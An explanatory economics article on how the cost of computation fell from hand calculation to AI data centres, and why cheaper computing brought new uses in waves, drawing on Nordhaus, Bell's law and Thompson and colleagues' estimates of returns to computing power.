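# Computing power and the uses it made possible, from business data processing to AI

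## What is computing power, and how much cheaper has it become?

Computing power is the rate at which a machine carries out a standard set of calculations, usually stated in operations per second. The cost of computation is the inflation-adjusted price of a fixed amount of that power, and it has fallen by a factor of more than ten billion since the 1940s. Over the same period, computers spread from a few military and university laboratories to company accounts departments, then to desks, homes and pockets. Most recently, they have begun to run AI models that write, program and prove theorems.

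Economists study how the history of computing power connects to the history of its uses. Cheap calculation explains only part of why computers spread, because people also needed software, networks and skills. Measured productivity gains arrived years late, and some groups benefited far more than others. People now cite this history in arguments about how quickly AI will change work and incomes.

A few terms recur in those arguments. A *threshold* is the level of computing power or cost at which a given use first becomes possible or worth paying for. Possible and worth paying for can be far apart. A computer that needs two days to work out tomorrow's weather is useless to a forecaster at any price, so computer forecasting had to wait for speed. Payroll is different: early computers could do it, and a firm mostly had to ask whether the machine cost less than the clerks. An *application wave*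 is a group of new uses that spreads in the years after computers cross one or more thresholds. A *complement* is something a technology needs in order to be useful, such as software, networks, skills or new procedures. (A smartphone with no mobile network and no apps is a camera with a calculator in it.)

Computers are also the standard modern example of a *general-purpose technology*. Steam power and electricity are the usual older examples. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who developed the idea in the 1990s, said such technologies have three features: many industries use them, they keep improving for a long time, and they prompt inventions in the industries that use them. The third feature creates a loop in which cheaper chips make more software worth writing, and the new software gives people a reason to buy better chips.

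| Application wave | Main years of spread | Typical machine | Typical user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business records | 1950s–1970s | Mainframe in its own room | Large firm or government agency |
| Personal computing | Late 1970s–1990s | Desktop computer | Office worker, later the household |
| Internet | Mid-1990s–2000s | Desktop or laptop connected to remote servers | Households and businesses of all sizes |
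| Smartphones | Late 2000s–2010s | Touchscreen phone | Most adults, including many who never owned a computer |
| AI | 2020s | Data centre full of AI chips, at the other end of a phone or laptop | Anyone with an internet connection |

The dates are rough and the waves overlap. Later machines mostly added to the earlier ones rather than replacing them; banks, for example, still run mainframes. Several rows match what the engineer Gordon Bell called a computer class, a group of computers in one price range with their own software, interface and market.

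### A clerk as the unit of measurement

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) provides the longest record of the cost of computation. It covers the price and performance of 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculating machines to the Dell computers of 2006, and compares them all with a person calculating by hand. One unit of computing power is that of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds.

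One of the formulas behind the index, which he took from the roboticist Hans Moravec, gives an idea of how this works:

computing power = (6 + log₂ memory + word length ÷ 2) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8)

The numerator is a rough count of the information, in bits, that the machine handles in one step. The denominator is the average time a step takes when there are seven additions to every multiplication. The clerk's five-digit numbers are about 16.6 bits long, and the index sets memory for manual work at 3.3 bits, or one decimal digit. The clerk's numerator is therefore 6 + 1.7 + 8.3 = 16.0 and the denominator is (49 + 80) ÷ 8 = 16.1, which gives a score of almost exactly one.

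No single test can cover both a Victorian adding machine and a modern computer, so the index links several different tests. Until about 1944 it uses addition time, because nearly all commercial machines only added. Where a machine could not multiply, Nordhaus assumed that its operator multiplied by adding repeatedly. For the decades after the war he mainly used a formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, which also includes the time a machine spends reading data and printing results. For recent machines he used suites of real programs. The best-known suites, from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), include programs that compile code, play chess, recognise images and simulate crashes.

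Joining two tests requires a machine with a score on both. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), which extends the same approach to 2022, describes a typical join. A Cisco server scored 83 on the 2006 version of a SPEC test and 9.86 on the 2017 version. Coyle and Hampton divided every score on the 2017 version by 9.86 and multiplied it by 83, so a machine that scored 19.72 on the new test, twice the Cisco server's score, gets 166 on the old scale.

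An index with this many links could drift. As a check, a colleague of Nordhaus ran a small program on a Dell computer that did 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. Moravec's formula then put the machine's computing power at 470 billion times a clerk's, and the chained index put it at 410 billion times. The two figures are close for a series that spans twelve orders of magnitude, but the check covers only plain arithmetic, the one job that clerks and modern computers have in common.

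Price is simpler to calculate. Each machine's hourly cost is 10 per cent of its purchase price for annual interest after inflation and another 10 per cent for depreciation, divided by 2,000 hours of use a year, plus running costs. A $1,000 computer therefore costs $200 a year, or ten cents an hour, before electricity.

The early data are weak. Of 32 technologies from before 1940, only 12 have figures that Nordhaus considers reasonably reliable, and estimates for early machines vary by as much as a factor of three. For later machines, AI Impacts' *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset*, transcribed from an earlier version of the study, comes with a warning that the numbers look orders of magnitude away from other sources, and the group had not looked into why. That is a good reason not to rely on any single price in the series. It matters less for the rate of decline, because an error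 that multiplies every price by the same factor doesn't change the ratio between two years.

### A fall of several trillion-fold

By 2006, computing power was about two trillion times the clerk's. The price of a calculation had fallen 7.1-trillion-fold after inflation. Relative to wages, it had fallen 73-trillion-fold, because hourly wages had risen about tenfold after inflation. The study's abstract gives the full range as 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion. The table shows the median machine of each period.

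| Period | Computing power (manual = 1) | Cost of a million standard calculations (2006 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | 458 |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | 92 |
| 1940–1949 | 1,670 | 26 |
| 1950–1959 | 118,000 | 0.76 (corrected) |
| 1960–1969 | 2.9 million | 0.034 |
| 1970–1979 | 75 million | 0.00059 |
| 1980–1989 | 150 million | 0.000047 |
| 1990–1999 | 40 billion | 0.000000021 |
| 2000–2006 | 839 billion | 0.00000000014 |

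In the first row, a million calculations at one unit of power take a million seconds, or 278 hours. At 1850 wages, those hours cost $458 in 2006 money.

The 1950s figure corrects the $76.40 in Nordhaus's original table, which would mean that the price tripled between the 1940s and the 1950s. The growth rates he derives from the same table show the price falling by 39 per cent a year from the 1940s to the 1950s and by 43 per cent a year from the 1950s to the 1960s, and both rates fit a figure of about 76 cents. His labour costs fit it too. He lists the same calculations as costing 0.0709 hours of work, so a price of $76.40 would imply an average wage of more than $1,000 an hour. The obvious explanation is a misplaced decimal point.

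Very little of the fall in the cost of computing came before the Second World War. In a test that the Burroughs company published in 1909, a clerk with an adding machine was six times as fast as a clerk without one. As late as 1946, at a contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion averaged 75 seconds on a set of additions that took the US Army's best local operator of an electric calculator 120 seconds. Still, a sixfold gain in speed was enough to create an industry. Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers had built a total of about 690 mechanical calculators by 1880 and about 910,000 by 1920. For bookkeepers, it was enough that a machine was reliable and cost less than the time it saved.

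His statistical test puts the break in the trend at 1944, though the data do not distinguish that year from the years around it. Before the break, the fall in the price of computing power was too small to distinguish from zero. In the decade after 1945, the price fell 45 per cent a year. The timing matches the move from gears and relays, which work by moving pieces of metal, to electronic circuits.

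These percentages are logarithmic rates, a convention that makes fast changes easier to add up. They look larger than everyday percentages. For example, a price that halves in a year has fallen at a logarithmic rate of 69 per cent, because the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693. From 1945 to 1980 the cost of computation fell at a logarithmic rate of 37 per cent a year, which means it fell by 31 per cent each year and halved about every 22 months. After 1980 the rate was 64 per cent, and the cost halved about every 13 months. Compounding makes the difference between such rates very large. A rate of 37 per cent over 35 years makes calculation some 420,000 times cheaper, while 64 per cent over the 26 years to 2006 makes it about 17 million times cheaper.

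Nordhaus names the 1970s as the one slow period, with a rate of "only 22 percent per year!", though the stretch of his regression with that rate runs from 1975 to 1985. He could not settle the timing or the cause of the slowdown. His table also shows that the median machine of the 1980s was only twice as powerful as that of the 1970s, yet its calculations cost a twelfth as much. The arrival of small personal computers in the sample during those years may fully explain this difference. If a typical new computer was far cheaper than an old one, it did not have to be much faster to make calculations cheaper.

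Supercomputers of the 2000s were far more powerful than personal computers, but their computing power was also more expensive per unit. The fastest one in November 2006, IBM's Blue Gene/L, had about 53,000 times the power of the best personal computer in the sample. Buyers paid a large premium to have so much power in one machine. A stock IBM supercomputer of 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of performance as a Dell of 2004.

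Official statistics show a much slower decline. US government price indexes for computers fell by between 18 and 31 per cent a year over various periods from 1969 to 2004, while the price of computing power fell by 51 to 58 per cent a year in comparable periods. The gap arises partly because government statisticians estimated what each feature of a computer, such as its memory or disk drive, was worth to buyers, and none of their current indexes included a direct measure of performance. It also arises because a computer is no longer mostly a device for computing. In late 2005 the processor in an $809 Dell desktop cost $218, and the rest of the money went on disks, ports, software, assembly and a box, which did not get cheaper nearly as fast. The official figures can therefore be roughly right for the price of a computer while the higher figures are roughly right for the price of a calculation.

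### Moore's law and what ended around 2004

Most people who have heard of this trend know it as Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit was doubling every year and expected this to continue. Transistors are the tiny electronic switches that make up a chip's circuits. In 1975 Moore lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. Writers now usually quote a doubling time of 18 to 24 months, which is a logarithmic growth rate of 35 to 46 per cent a year.

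Moore's law describes the density of chips, but computing power also depends on the processor's speed and design and on its memory. A processor has an internal clock, and each instruction takes a certain number of ticks. A chip that ticks 100 million times a second and needs two ticks per instruction executes 50 million instructions a second. Engineers can raise that number with a faster clock or a design that needs fewer ticks, but a memory too slow to keep the processor busy lowers it. Nordhaus found that between 1982 and 2001 computing power grew 18 per cent a year faster than Moore's law alone would suggest. The price of computing power had also been falling by more than 40 per cent a year for two decades when Moore wrote his article, so the law cannot account for that early decline.

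For a long time, a second regularity made the extra transistors especially valuable. Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, is the rule that a chip's power consumption depends on its area, not on how many transistors it holds. As transistors shrank, each needed proportionally less power, so manufacturers could double the number on a chip of the same size, and run them faster, without the chip using more electricity or getting hotter.

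This stopped working around 2004. Very small transistors leak current even when they are off, and designers could no longer lower the voltage enough to make up for it. Clock speeds stalled within a couple of years. Moore's law continued, so manufacturers used the additional transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip.

Several cores greatly speed up work that splits into independent parts, such as serving web pages to thousands of visitors, but they help much less with a calculation in which every step depends on the one before. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) notes that engineers had historically defined performance by how fast a computer could run a single-threaded program, one that does its steps in sequence. Improvement in that kind of performance slowed, so from the mid-2000s on, how much cheaper computing has become depends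 on what one wants to compute.

### Prices since 2000

Coyle and Hampton matched SPEC scores to the prices of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers. They distinguished how fast a machine finishes one task from how fast it gets through many at once. They also looked at graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally made for video games and do thousands of simple calculations in parallel. AI developers have relied on GPUs since about 2010.

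They used base-10 logarithms, so their results are not directly comparable with the older series. Their headline figure for CPUs after 2015, a decline of 1.4 per cent a year, is 3.2 per cent on Nordhaus's scale. The table below gives all their rates on his scale.

| Annual logarithmic fall in the cost of computation | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, one task at a time (whole-number arithmetic) | 25% | 14% | 6% (uncertain) |
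| CPU, many tasks at once (whole-number arithmetic) | 59% | 25% | 12% |
| CPU, average of four tests | 45% | 21% | 3% |
| GPU | no data | 33% (from 2006) | 19% |

Over the whole period, CPU calculation became roughly a hundred times cheaper. In the older series, the price fell by a factor of ten thousand between 1990 and 2010. The two series are not strictly comparable, because one tracks the price of a chip and the other the price of a whole computer, and the SPEC sample leans towards expensive servers. But these differences in method are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

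The figure of 3 per cent for recent years is less robust because it depends heavily on one of the four tests behind it. That test measures the speed of single tasks in decimal arithmetic, and the price of that speed rose by 14 per cent a year after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that AI and other heavy scientific computing had increased demand for chips that do this well, and that pandemic shortages may have raised prices further. Without that test, the average decline is about 9 per cent. So CPU prices were still falling, but much more slowly than earlier buyers had come to expect.

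How much GPUs have contributed to the fall in computing prices depends on what share of the world's computing runs on them, and nobody has good figures for that. Coyle and Hampton tried several assumptions. If GPUs did only 5 per cent of the work by 2022, the overall price was falling by about 4 per cent a year; if they did half, it was falling by 19 per cent. A firm that kept its accounts on ordinary servers saw the slower decline, and a laboratory training neural networks saw something like the faster one. Renting made little difference. The price of cloud computing, which is computing power that customers rent by the hour from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, fell fastest around the end of 2013, when new competitors entered the British market, and more slowly afterwards.

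The price of computing power falls by less than a fifth a year, but the amount available for AI has recently grown much faster. Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That growth has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, according to Epoch AI, the research group that publishes these estimates. The total stock, as opposed to newly sold chips, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

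These figures measure quantities, not prices. Capacity grows both when chips improve and when companies buy more of them. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is a logarithmic rate of 92 per cent. If AI chips went on getting cheaper at the GPU rate of 2015–2022 (a substantial assumption, since those data stop before the boom), falling prices would account for about a fifth of the growth and extra spending for the rest. Cheaper calculation accounted for most of the growth in the earlier record, whereas the AI build-out depends much more on investors' willingness to keep paying.

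### What the price of a calculation leaves out

An ideal index, as Nordhaus describes it, would follow a changing list of tasks, each priced separately and weighted by its importance to users. It would even include tasks that no machine could yet do, at the price where demand for them falls to zero. Nobody has the data for such an index. SPEC instead gives equal weight to each program in its suite, so a quantum physics simulation counts as much as a common office job.

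Tasks that were once impossible create the largest gap. An index that covered only addition would look much like the existing one, since computing power has grown at nearly the same pace as addition speed. An index of what people do with computers today would have fallen faster, because no sum of money could have bought a medical scan or a web search in 1900. Nordhaus therefore thinks that his estimates, which run into the trillions, understate the change if anything. This seems right, but a price series is not much help in measuring the rest of the change, because it tracks how much cheaper existing tasks become and doesn't register the arrival of new ones.

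An index of operations per second also misses improvements in software, which can reach the same answer with fewer operations. This effect is very large in AI. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a set of benchmark tests has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A count of operations can also miss improvements in hardware, because running a large AI model depends heavily on how quickly chips can move data. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

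Networks are the other large omission. In 1999 the researcher Paul Chwelos asked users and specialists what they valued in a computer. The top six answers were performance, memory, compatibility, network connections, standard parts and the operating system. Only performance and memory can be traced back more than a few decades. The other four are complements to computing power, or depend on complements, and their supply has not followed the price of chips. Coyle and Hampton start from productivity growth and reach a similar view. It slowed in the rich countries in the mid-2000s, about ten years before the cost of computation stopped falling quickly, so the slower fall in costs is a poor explanation. They conclude that computing power "is not the binding constraint on growth", and that the constraint is more likely to be firms' ability to reorganise around it.

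## Why does a steady fall in cost bring new uses in waves?

The cost of computation fell almost every year for decades, yet people remember the results as a handful of revolutions. The steady fall in cost can't explain these waves by itself. To understand what else causes them, it helps to consider when someone will pay for a single use.

### How long does a use have to wait?

Suppose a job needs *N* operations and each operation costs *c*. The complements (software, a network, staff training) cost *K*, and the result is worth *v* to whoever pays. For payroll, *v* is roughly what the clerks would have cost. The job becomes worth giving to a computer when

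N × c + K < v

So the cost of one operation has to fall below (v − K) ÷ N. The shortfall is the ratio of today's cost to that target. If the cost falls at a constant logarithmic rate *g*, then after *t* years it equals today's cost multiplied by e^(−gt), and it reaches the target when

t = ln(shortfall) ÷ g

If computing is a thousand times too expensive for some use, its cost will take about 19 years to fall far enough at 37 per cent a year and about 11 years at 64 per cent, the rates Nordhaus found before and after 1980. These rates are logarithmic, so the wait is the natural logarithm of 1,000, which is 6.91, divided by the rate. With an ordinary fall of 37 per cent each year, it would be 15 years. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* roughly supports the 11-year figure. It interprets an earlier version of the Nordhaus data as showing a tenfold improvement every four years in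 the 1980s and 1990s, which makes a thousandfold improvement take 12 years.

The wait depends on how fast costs fall. At the rates Coyle and Hampton measured for 2015–2022, the same thousandfold shortfall would take 36 years to close on GPUs and 58 years on CPUs doing many tasks at once.

Because the formula uses a logarithm, a millionfold shortfall takes only twice as long to close as a thousandfold one. If someone underestimates the operations a job needs by a factor of ten, their predicted date will be six years too early at the slower of Nordhaus's rates and less than four years too early at the faster. This is why uses that looked far too expensive to one generation of engineers were often routine for the next.

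The cost of complements, the other things a use needs besides computing, can delay the use or rule it out. Say a result is worth $100. If the complements cost $90, the computing has to cost less than $10, and at 64 per cent a year the wait is 3.6 years longer than it would be with free complements. If they cost $99, it is 7.2 years longer. If they cost $101, no price of computing is low enough, and the use isn't worthwhile until the complements get cheaper or the result becomes more valuable.

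*N* can change too. If software improvements reduce it at a logarithmic rate *a*, the wait shortens to ln(shortfall) ÷ (g + a).

Oil exploration is one use with a high *v*. Geologists send shock waves into the ground and work out the shape of the rock from the echoes. According to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), computers of the late 1970s could not solve the full equations for complicated ground, so companies pieced together two-dimensional slices. Three-dimensional modelling became possible by 1982. About 70 per cent of wells succeed with it, against 30 to 35 per cent without. A company therefore drills about 1.4 wells for each success instead of about three. An onshore well costs $4.9 million to $8.3 million, so the company saves between $7 million and $16 million per success. With savings that large, an oil company crosses the threshold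 long before a household does.

### Why uses arrive together

The model so far predicts a steady flow of new uses. If the shortfalls of different uses were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and cost fell at a constant rate, the same number of uses would become affordable every year.

New uses come in waves partly because many of them need nearly the same capabilities from a computer. Payroll, billing and stock control all read a record, do a little arithmetic and write the record back, so a machine that is good enough for one is good enough for the others. Scientific uses cluster in a similar way. Thompson and colleagues point out that finer approximations, deeper searches and repeated runs from slightly different starting points recur across science and engineering, and a computer powerful enough to run them in one field can usually run them in several.

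New uses also arrive together when the same missing complement has held them all up. For example, computing might become cheap enough for one use in 1975 and for four more in 1980, 1984, 1989 and 1993, but all five might also need a network that reaches ordinary homes. If the network arrives in 1995, all five become viable that year. To a newspaper reader this looks like a sudden revolution in computing, though the computing had been cheap enough for up to twenty years.

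The complement that a fast computer needs can be quite mundane, such as a tape drive or a printer. The Univac, one of the first computers sold to American businesses, was electronic and very fast by the standards of 1954. But Whiki's *Haigh and Ceruzzi 2021*, a set of extracts from Thomas Haigh and Paul Ceruzzi's *A New History of Modern Computing*, records that for General Electric the speed of computing was "of tertiary" importance. Most customers thought the revolutionary feature was magnetic tape. Staff using punched cards had to carry decks between machines that each did one operation on every card, whereas the Univac could run a long sequence of operations on a record from tape before it fetched the next. Its first printer managed only about ten characters a second, much too slow for the tape and processor, so a faster processor would not have helped a company that was waiting for its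 printer. The manufacturer later brought out a printer that printed a whole 130-character line at a time.

The last reason is that for most of this history buyers had to take a whole machine, while the formula assumes computing is sold by the operation, like electricity. A family might not pay $1,000 just to write letters, do its accounts or play games, but it might pay $1,000 to do all three. Once it owns the machine, it pays almost nothing extra for the computing that another use needs, so it can take up many uses that would never have justified buying a computer on their own. A new price range therefore brings in a new group of buyers and, at about the same time, a long list of small uses.

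### Bell's law

Gordon Bell, who had designed early minicomputers at the Digital Equipment Corporation, turned this last observation into a theory of the computer industry, which he set out in *Bell's Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes* (2008). Bell's law holds that a new class of computer forms about once a decade, and that an industry grows up around it, with its own hardware makers, software and sales channels.

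The decade comes from the chips. Bell reckoned that the number of components on a given area of chip rose a hundredfold every ten years, which is a doubling about every 18 months. Designers can use that improvement in different ways:

| Design path | What the designer does with better components | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same price, more power | Rebuilds an established class so that each generation does more for the same money | Successive mainframes |
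| Minimal computer | Builds the smallest and cheapest machine that is still useful | The minicomputers of the 1960s, and later the mobile phone |
| Largest possible | Pushes the technology, and the budget, to the limit | Supercomputers |

New classes of computer mostly come from the minimal path. An early example is the LGP-30 of the mid-1950s, which looked like an oversized office desk. According to Haigh and Ceruzzi, it had 113 vacuum tubes, against 5,400 in a Univac, and a complete system cost $30,000. Its makers sold more than 400. Fifty years later the gap in component counts was far wider. Phones and cameras used processor cores with fewer than 100,000 transistors, while the largest chips had over a billion.

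Low prices then increase sales, and higher production lowers costs further. According to Bell, each doubling of the total number of machines produced cuts their cost by 10 to 15 per cent. A class of machine that goes from ten thousand units to ten million doubles about ten times, cutting its cost to between a fifth and a third of the starting level, in addition to any savings from cheaper chips. He expected sales in 2010 to range from a few dozen computers at around $100 million each to billions of devices at under $100.

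This is also how cheap classes of computer absorb expensive ones. A cheap machine gets more powerful each year at the same price, and eventually it is good enough for people who used to need the next class up. Since it sells in much larger numbers, its maker can improve it faster. In Bell's chronology, personal computers had absorbed the engineering workstation by 1990. Groups of microprocessors sharing one memory displaced older minicomputers around 1990 and mainframes around 1995, and networks of such machines replaced custom-built supercomputers from the mid-1990s. The mainframes still running in banks now use microprocessors too. Single-purpose machines such as dedicated word processors lose out for the same reason, because a general-purpose computer can do the same job.

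Bell attached a condition to his law that people tend to drop when they quote it. For a new class of computer to form, disks, networks, displays and programming environments must improve at rates comparable to chips, and any of them can hold up the rest. Bell thought IBM had held back the personal computer by a decade when it chose an Intel processor that could address only a small amount of memory. The industry had to wait for Intel to change the design.

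AI in the 2020s does not fit Bell's law neatly. The law usually describes cheaper computers finding new buyers, but the AI wave did not begin that way. Most people use AI through a phone or laptop they already own. The new machine is the data centre these devices connect to, which belongs to the law's path of building the largest possible computers. Bell did, however, foresee small devices that drew on supercomputers with large stores of data.

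### What ten times the computing power buys

Both the threshold model and Bell's law assume that more computing improves performance on a task. Thompson and colleagues tried to measure the size of the improvement in five fields with long records. They measured computing in operations rather than dollars because a dollar buys far more computing each decade than it did the decade before.

| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from ten times the computing power | Yearly growth in computing power used | Share of variation explained |
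|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 38% | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 95% | 49% |
| Weather | Error in three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33°F less | 51% | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 145% | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Success rate of exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points | 70% | 85% |

In each case, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved by roughly equal steps. This happens in chess because a program looks ahead through the possible moves and scores the positions it reaches, and each extra turn multiplies the number of positions. If each side had ten possible moves at every turn, each extra turn would take ten times the work, so looking four turns ahead would mean scoring 10,000 positions and looking six ahead would mean scoring a million. Weather models have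 a similar problem, since doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the computing. Forecasters' common goal of a one-kilometre grid, with more detail in each cell, would take about 2,000 times as much computing. Falling prices would cover that increase in 12 years at Nordhaus's faster rate, or in 40 years at the recent GPU rate.

Thompson and colleagues contrast this with the usual assumption in economics, a power law, in which a given percentage rise in an input always raises output by a fixed percentage. The contrast is weaker than they make it sound, because the power laws they fitted to the same data do about as well, explaining 80 per cent of the variation in chess and 63 per cent in Go. The exponents are only 0.02 to 0.11, so ten times the computing raises a chess program's rating by about 12 per cent. Under either model, steady progress from computing requires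 repeatedly multiplying the amount used.

### Chess as a worked case

Elo ratings measure playing strength from game results. For chess programs, a tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 Elo points, and a player with that lead over an opponent should score about 80 per cent against them. The computing power used by chess programs grew by 38 per cent a year between 1957, when a program on an IBM mainframe first played a full game, and 2019. That is a tenfold increase about every seven years, which should have added about 34 points a year, and programs gained 37.6.

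Steady improvement can bring waves of interest because many people start to care only when machines pass a threshold that matters to them. Chess programs improved at much the same pace for the forty years before one beat the world champion, but few people outside the field had reason to care until then.

In a 1995 paper, the IBM team building Deep Blue to beat Garry Kasparov planned on a gain of 200 Elo points for every tenfold increase in speed. Their earlier machine, Deep Thought, searched about 700,000 positions a second when it beat a grandmaster in tournament play in 1988. IBM's *Deep Blue* gives the later computer's speed as 200 million positions a second, which is 286 times as fast and worth about 490 points by the team's planning figure. A player needs a rating of 2,500 to qualify as a grandmaster, and Kasparov's was around 2,800, so the estimated gain was larger than the gap of about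 300 points between them.

If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 200 points, closing a gap of 300 points takes about 32 times the computing power. At 64 per cent a year, falling prices alone would provide that in five and a half years. IBM also designed chips solely for playing chess. Thompson and colleagues give their number as 480, while *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a report on the 1997 match, gives 512. A sponsor with enough money and a narrow enough task doesn't have to wait for the general price of computing to fall.

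Kasparov won the first match, in February 1996, by 4–2, although Deep Blue won the opening game, according to Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)*. He lost the rematch in May 1997 by 3½–2½. (Thompson and colleagues misdate his defeat to 1996.) Deep Blue was about twice as fast in the rematch. The team estimated that doubling the speed adds 60 rating points, but Deep Blue's improvement from two points out of six to three and a half corresponds to a gain of about 180. Six games are far too few for that figure to be reliable, but the team also credited more than speed. Murray Campbell, one of the designers, told AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* that they had doubled the size of the system and also "added a lot more knowledge about chess" to its hardware. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin had worked full-time on that knowledge since August 1996.

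Thompson and colleagues cite a test which found that a modern chess program would have reached Kasparov's level on a single 100-megahertz 486 chip, the sort of processor found in personal computers in 1994. In that sense, ordinary hardware was good enough three years before Deep Blue's rematch with Kasparov. The missing complement was a program that nobody yet knew how to write, and Deep Blue made up for its absence with enormous speed.

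Spending on chess hardware peaked around the two Kasparov matches and then fell, because sponsors had little more to gain once a machine had beaten the champion. About twenty years later, in 2016, AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a leading Go professional. AlphaGo used very roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue.

### How much of this is cause and effect?

"Explained" in the table above is a statistical term meaning that a line drawn through the data, with computing power on a logarithmic scale, reproduces that share of the differences in performance. Computing power and chess ratings both rose for sixty years, and two rising series will correlate even if neither affects the other. Many other things also rose over that period, including the skill of programmers.

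A standard check is to compare changes instead of levels, to see whether performance jumped when computing power jumped from one observation to the next. Thompson and colleagues ran this check in an appendix, and the results are much less impressive than those for levels.

| Field | Gain per tenfold increase, from levels | Gain per tenfold increase, from changes | Variation explained, from levels | Variation explained, from changes |
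|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 points | 93 points | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 246 points | 209 points | 49% | 24% |
| Weather (three days) | 0.33°F | 0.21°F | 94% | 37% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points | 7.5 points | 87% | 95% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points | 22 percentage points | 85% | 18% |

For weather forecasts four to seven days ahead, the effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Protein folding is the exception, but that result is based on only four changes. Thompson and colleagues read about 200 papers from the field's regular competition and found usable figures on computing power for only five models.

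They reply that the check is harsh because it requires performance to improve immediately, while programmers may need years to take advantage of a new machine. They also rely on experiments rather than the regressions. For example, the US weather agency can let a calculation that normally has to finish in an hour run for two, and see whether the forecast improves. An improvement is evidence that a computer twice as fast would help, and the agency uses such tests when it asks for funding. Organisations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on bigger machines, which they would be unlikely to do if the machines made no difference.

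This is persuasive evidence that computing helps, but it is less persuasive about how much, and one of the paper's own experiments suggests why. The Rosetta@home project, which borrows volunteers' computers, ran the same protein-folding software with varying amounts of computing. Each tenfold increase added between 0.3 and 0.8 points out of 100, according to the coefficients in the appendix. (The text says 3 to 8 per cent, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.) Across different models, with different software, the figure was 6.7. Most of that larger gain therefore seems to reflect better methods that arrived along with bigger computers. Some of those methods would have been useless without the computers, so neither software nor hardware deserves all the credit for the difference.

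The oil result is the least reliable. Thompson and colleagues set out to study four companies but kept only BP, because two others had too little data and the fourth's records looked wrong. They estimate that each tenfold increase in computing raises BP's success rate by 43 percentage points, while the growing scarcity of easy oil lowers it by 14 points a year. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, so these estimates imply that computing raised the success rate by about 228 points and scarcity lowered it by 294, on a scale that runs from 0 to 100. Because the two effects are so large and must nearly cancel out, a small error in the estimate of one produces a large error in the other.

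So the range of 49 to 94 per cent is best read as the share of progress that came with more computing power, including programmers' work to make use of it. This combined share is nearly enough for the threshold model, because buyers don't care whether a forecast got better because of the chip or the code. But the difference matters a good deal to someone who wants to predict the next threshold from hardware prices alone.

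### Markets as well as machines

Economists who study the computer industry have a different objection, that the account so far gives engineering too much weight. In *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999) studied thirty years of competition between computer makers and argued that the important contest was between platforms rather than firms. A platform is a set of compatible hardware, software and skills that buyers and sellers have settled on, such as IBM's System/360 mainframes. A company with years of programs written for one platform will not leave it just because another offers cheaper calculations.

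New platforms therefore rarely competed with old ones at first. Minicomputer makers sold to laboratories and engineers, and personal computer makers sold to individuals, customers whom the mainframe business served poorly or not at all. A platform challenged older ones for their customers only after it had grown among its own. Bresnahan and Greenstein call this indirect entry.

Bell describes much the same sequence and attributes it mainly to chips, but his dates are also consistent with the economists' explanation. By his account, fast microprocessors matched the performance of minicomputers and mainframes around 1985, but displaced minicomputers around 1990 and mainframes around 1995. Those gaps of five and ten years are hard to explain by technical capability alone, but they make sense if customers had to rewrite software, retrain staff and convince themselves that the new suppliers would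 still exist in a few years.

The formula can account for this, up to a point, because *K* includes the cost of switching. That cost is high for a bank with many mainframe programs and close to zero for someone who has never owned a computer, which is a reasonable explanation of why new classes of computer so often start with new users. But *K* and *v* then differ from buyer to buyer and depend on what other buyers do, since a platform with more users attracts more software. Neither can be read off a chart of chip prices. The chart does give a rough earliest date for a purchase by a buyer with a given budget, though the actual date can be many years later, and which machine the buyer chooses depends largely on the market.

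### Are the waves only visible afterwards?

A harder problem is that historians choose where one wave ends and the next begins after they know how things turned out. Haigh and Ceruzzi show how much the choice depends on when the historian is writing. Each generation has traced the origins of whatever computers were doing at the time. Herman Goldstine, who had worked on the wartime computer ENIAC, treated computing as a branch of scientific calculation and ended his history's main story in the 1940s. Michael Williams, in a book of 1985, started with the first number systems and reached electronic computers only in the last third. In the following decade historians turned to business computing, and Martin Campbell-Kelly and William Aspray replaced the slide rules and astrolabes in the opening chapters with filing cabinets and office machines. Haigh and Ceruzzi include games consoles, iPods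 and smartphone apps.

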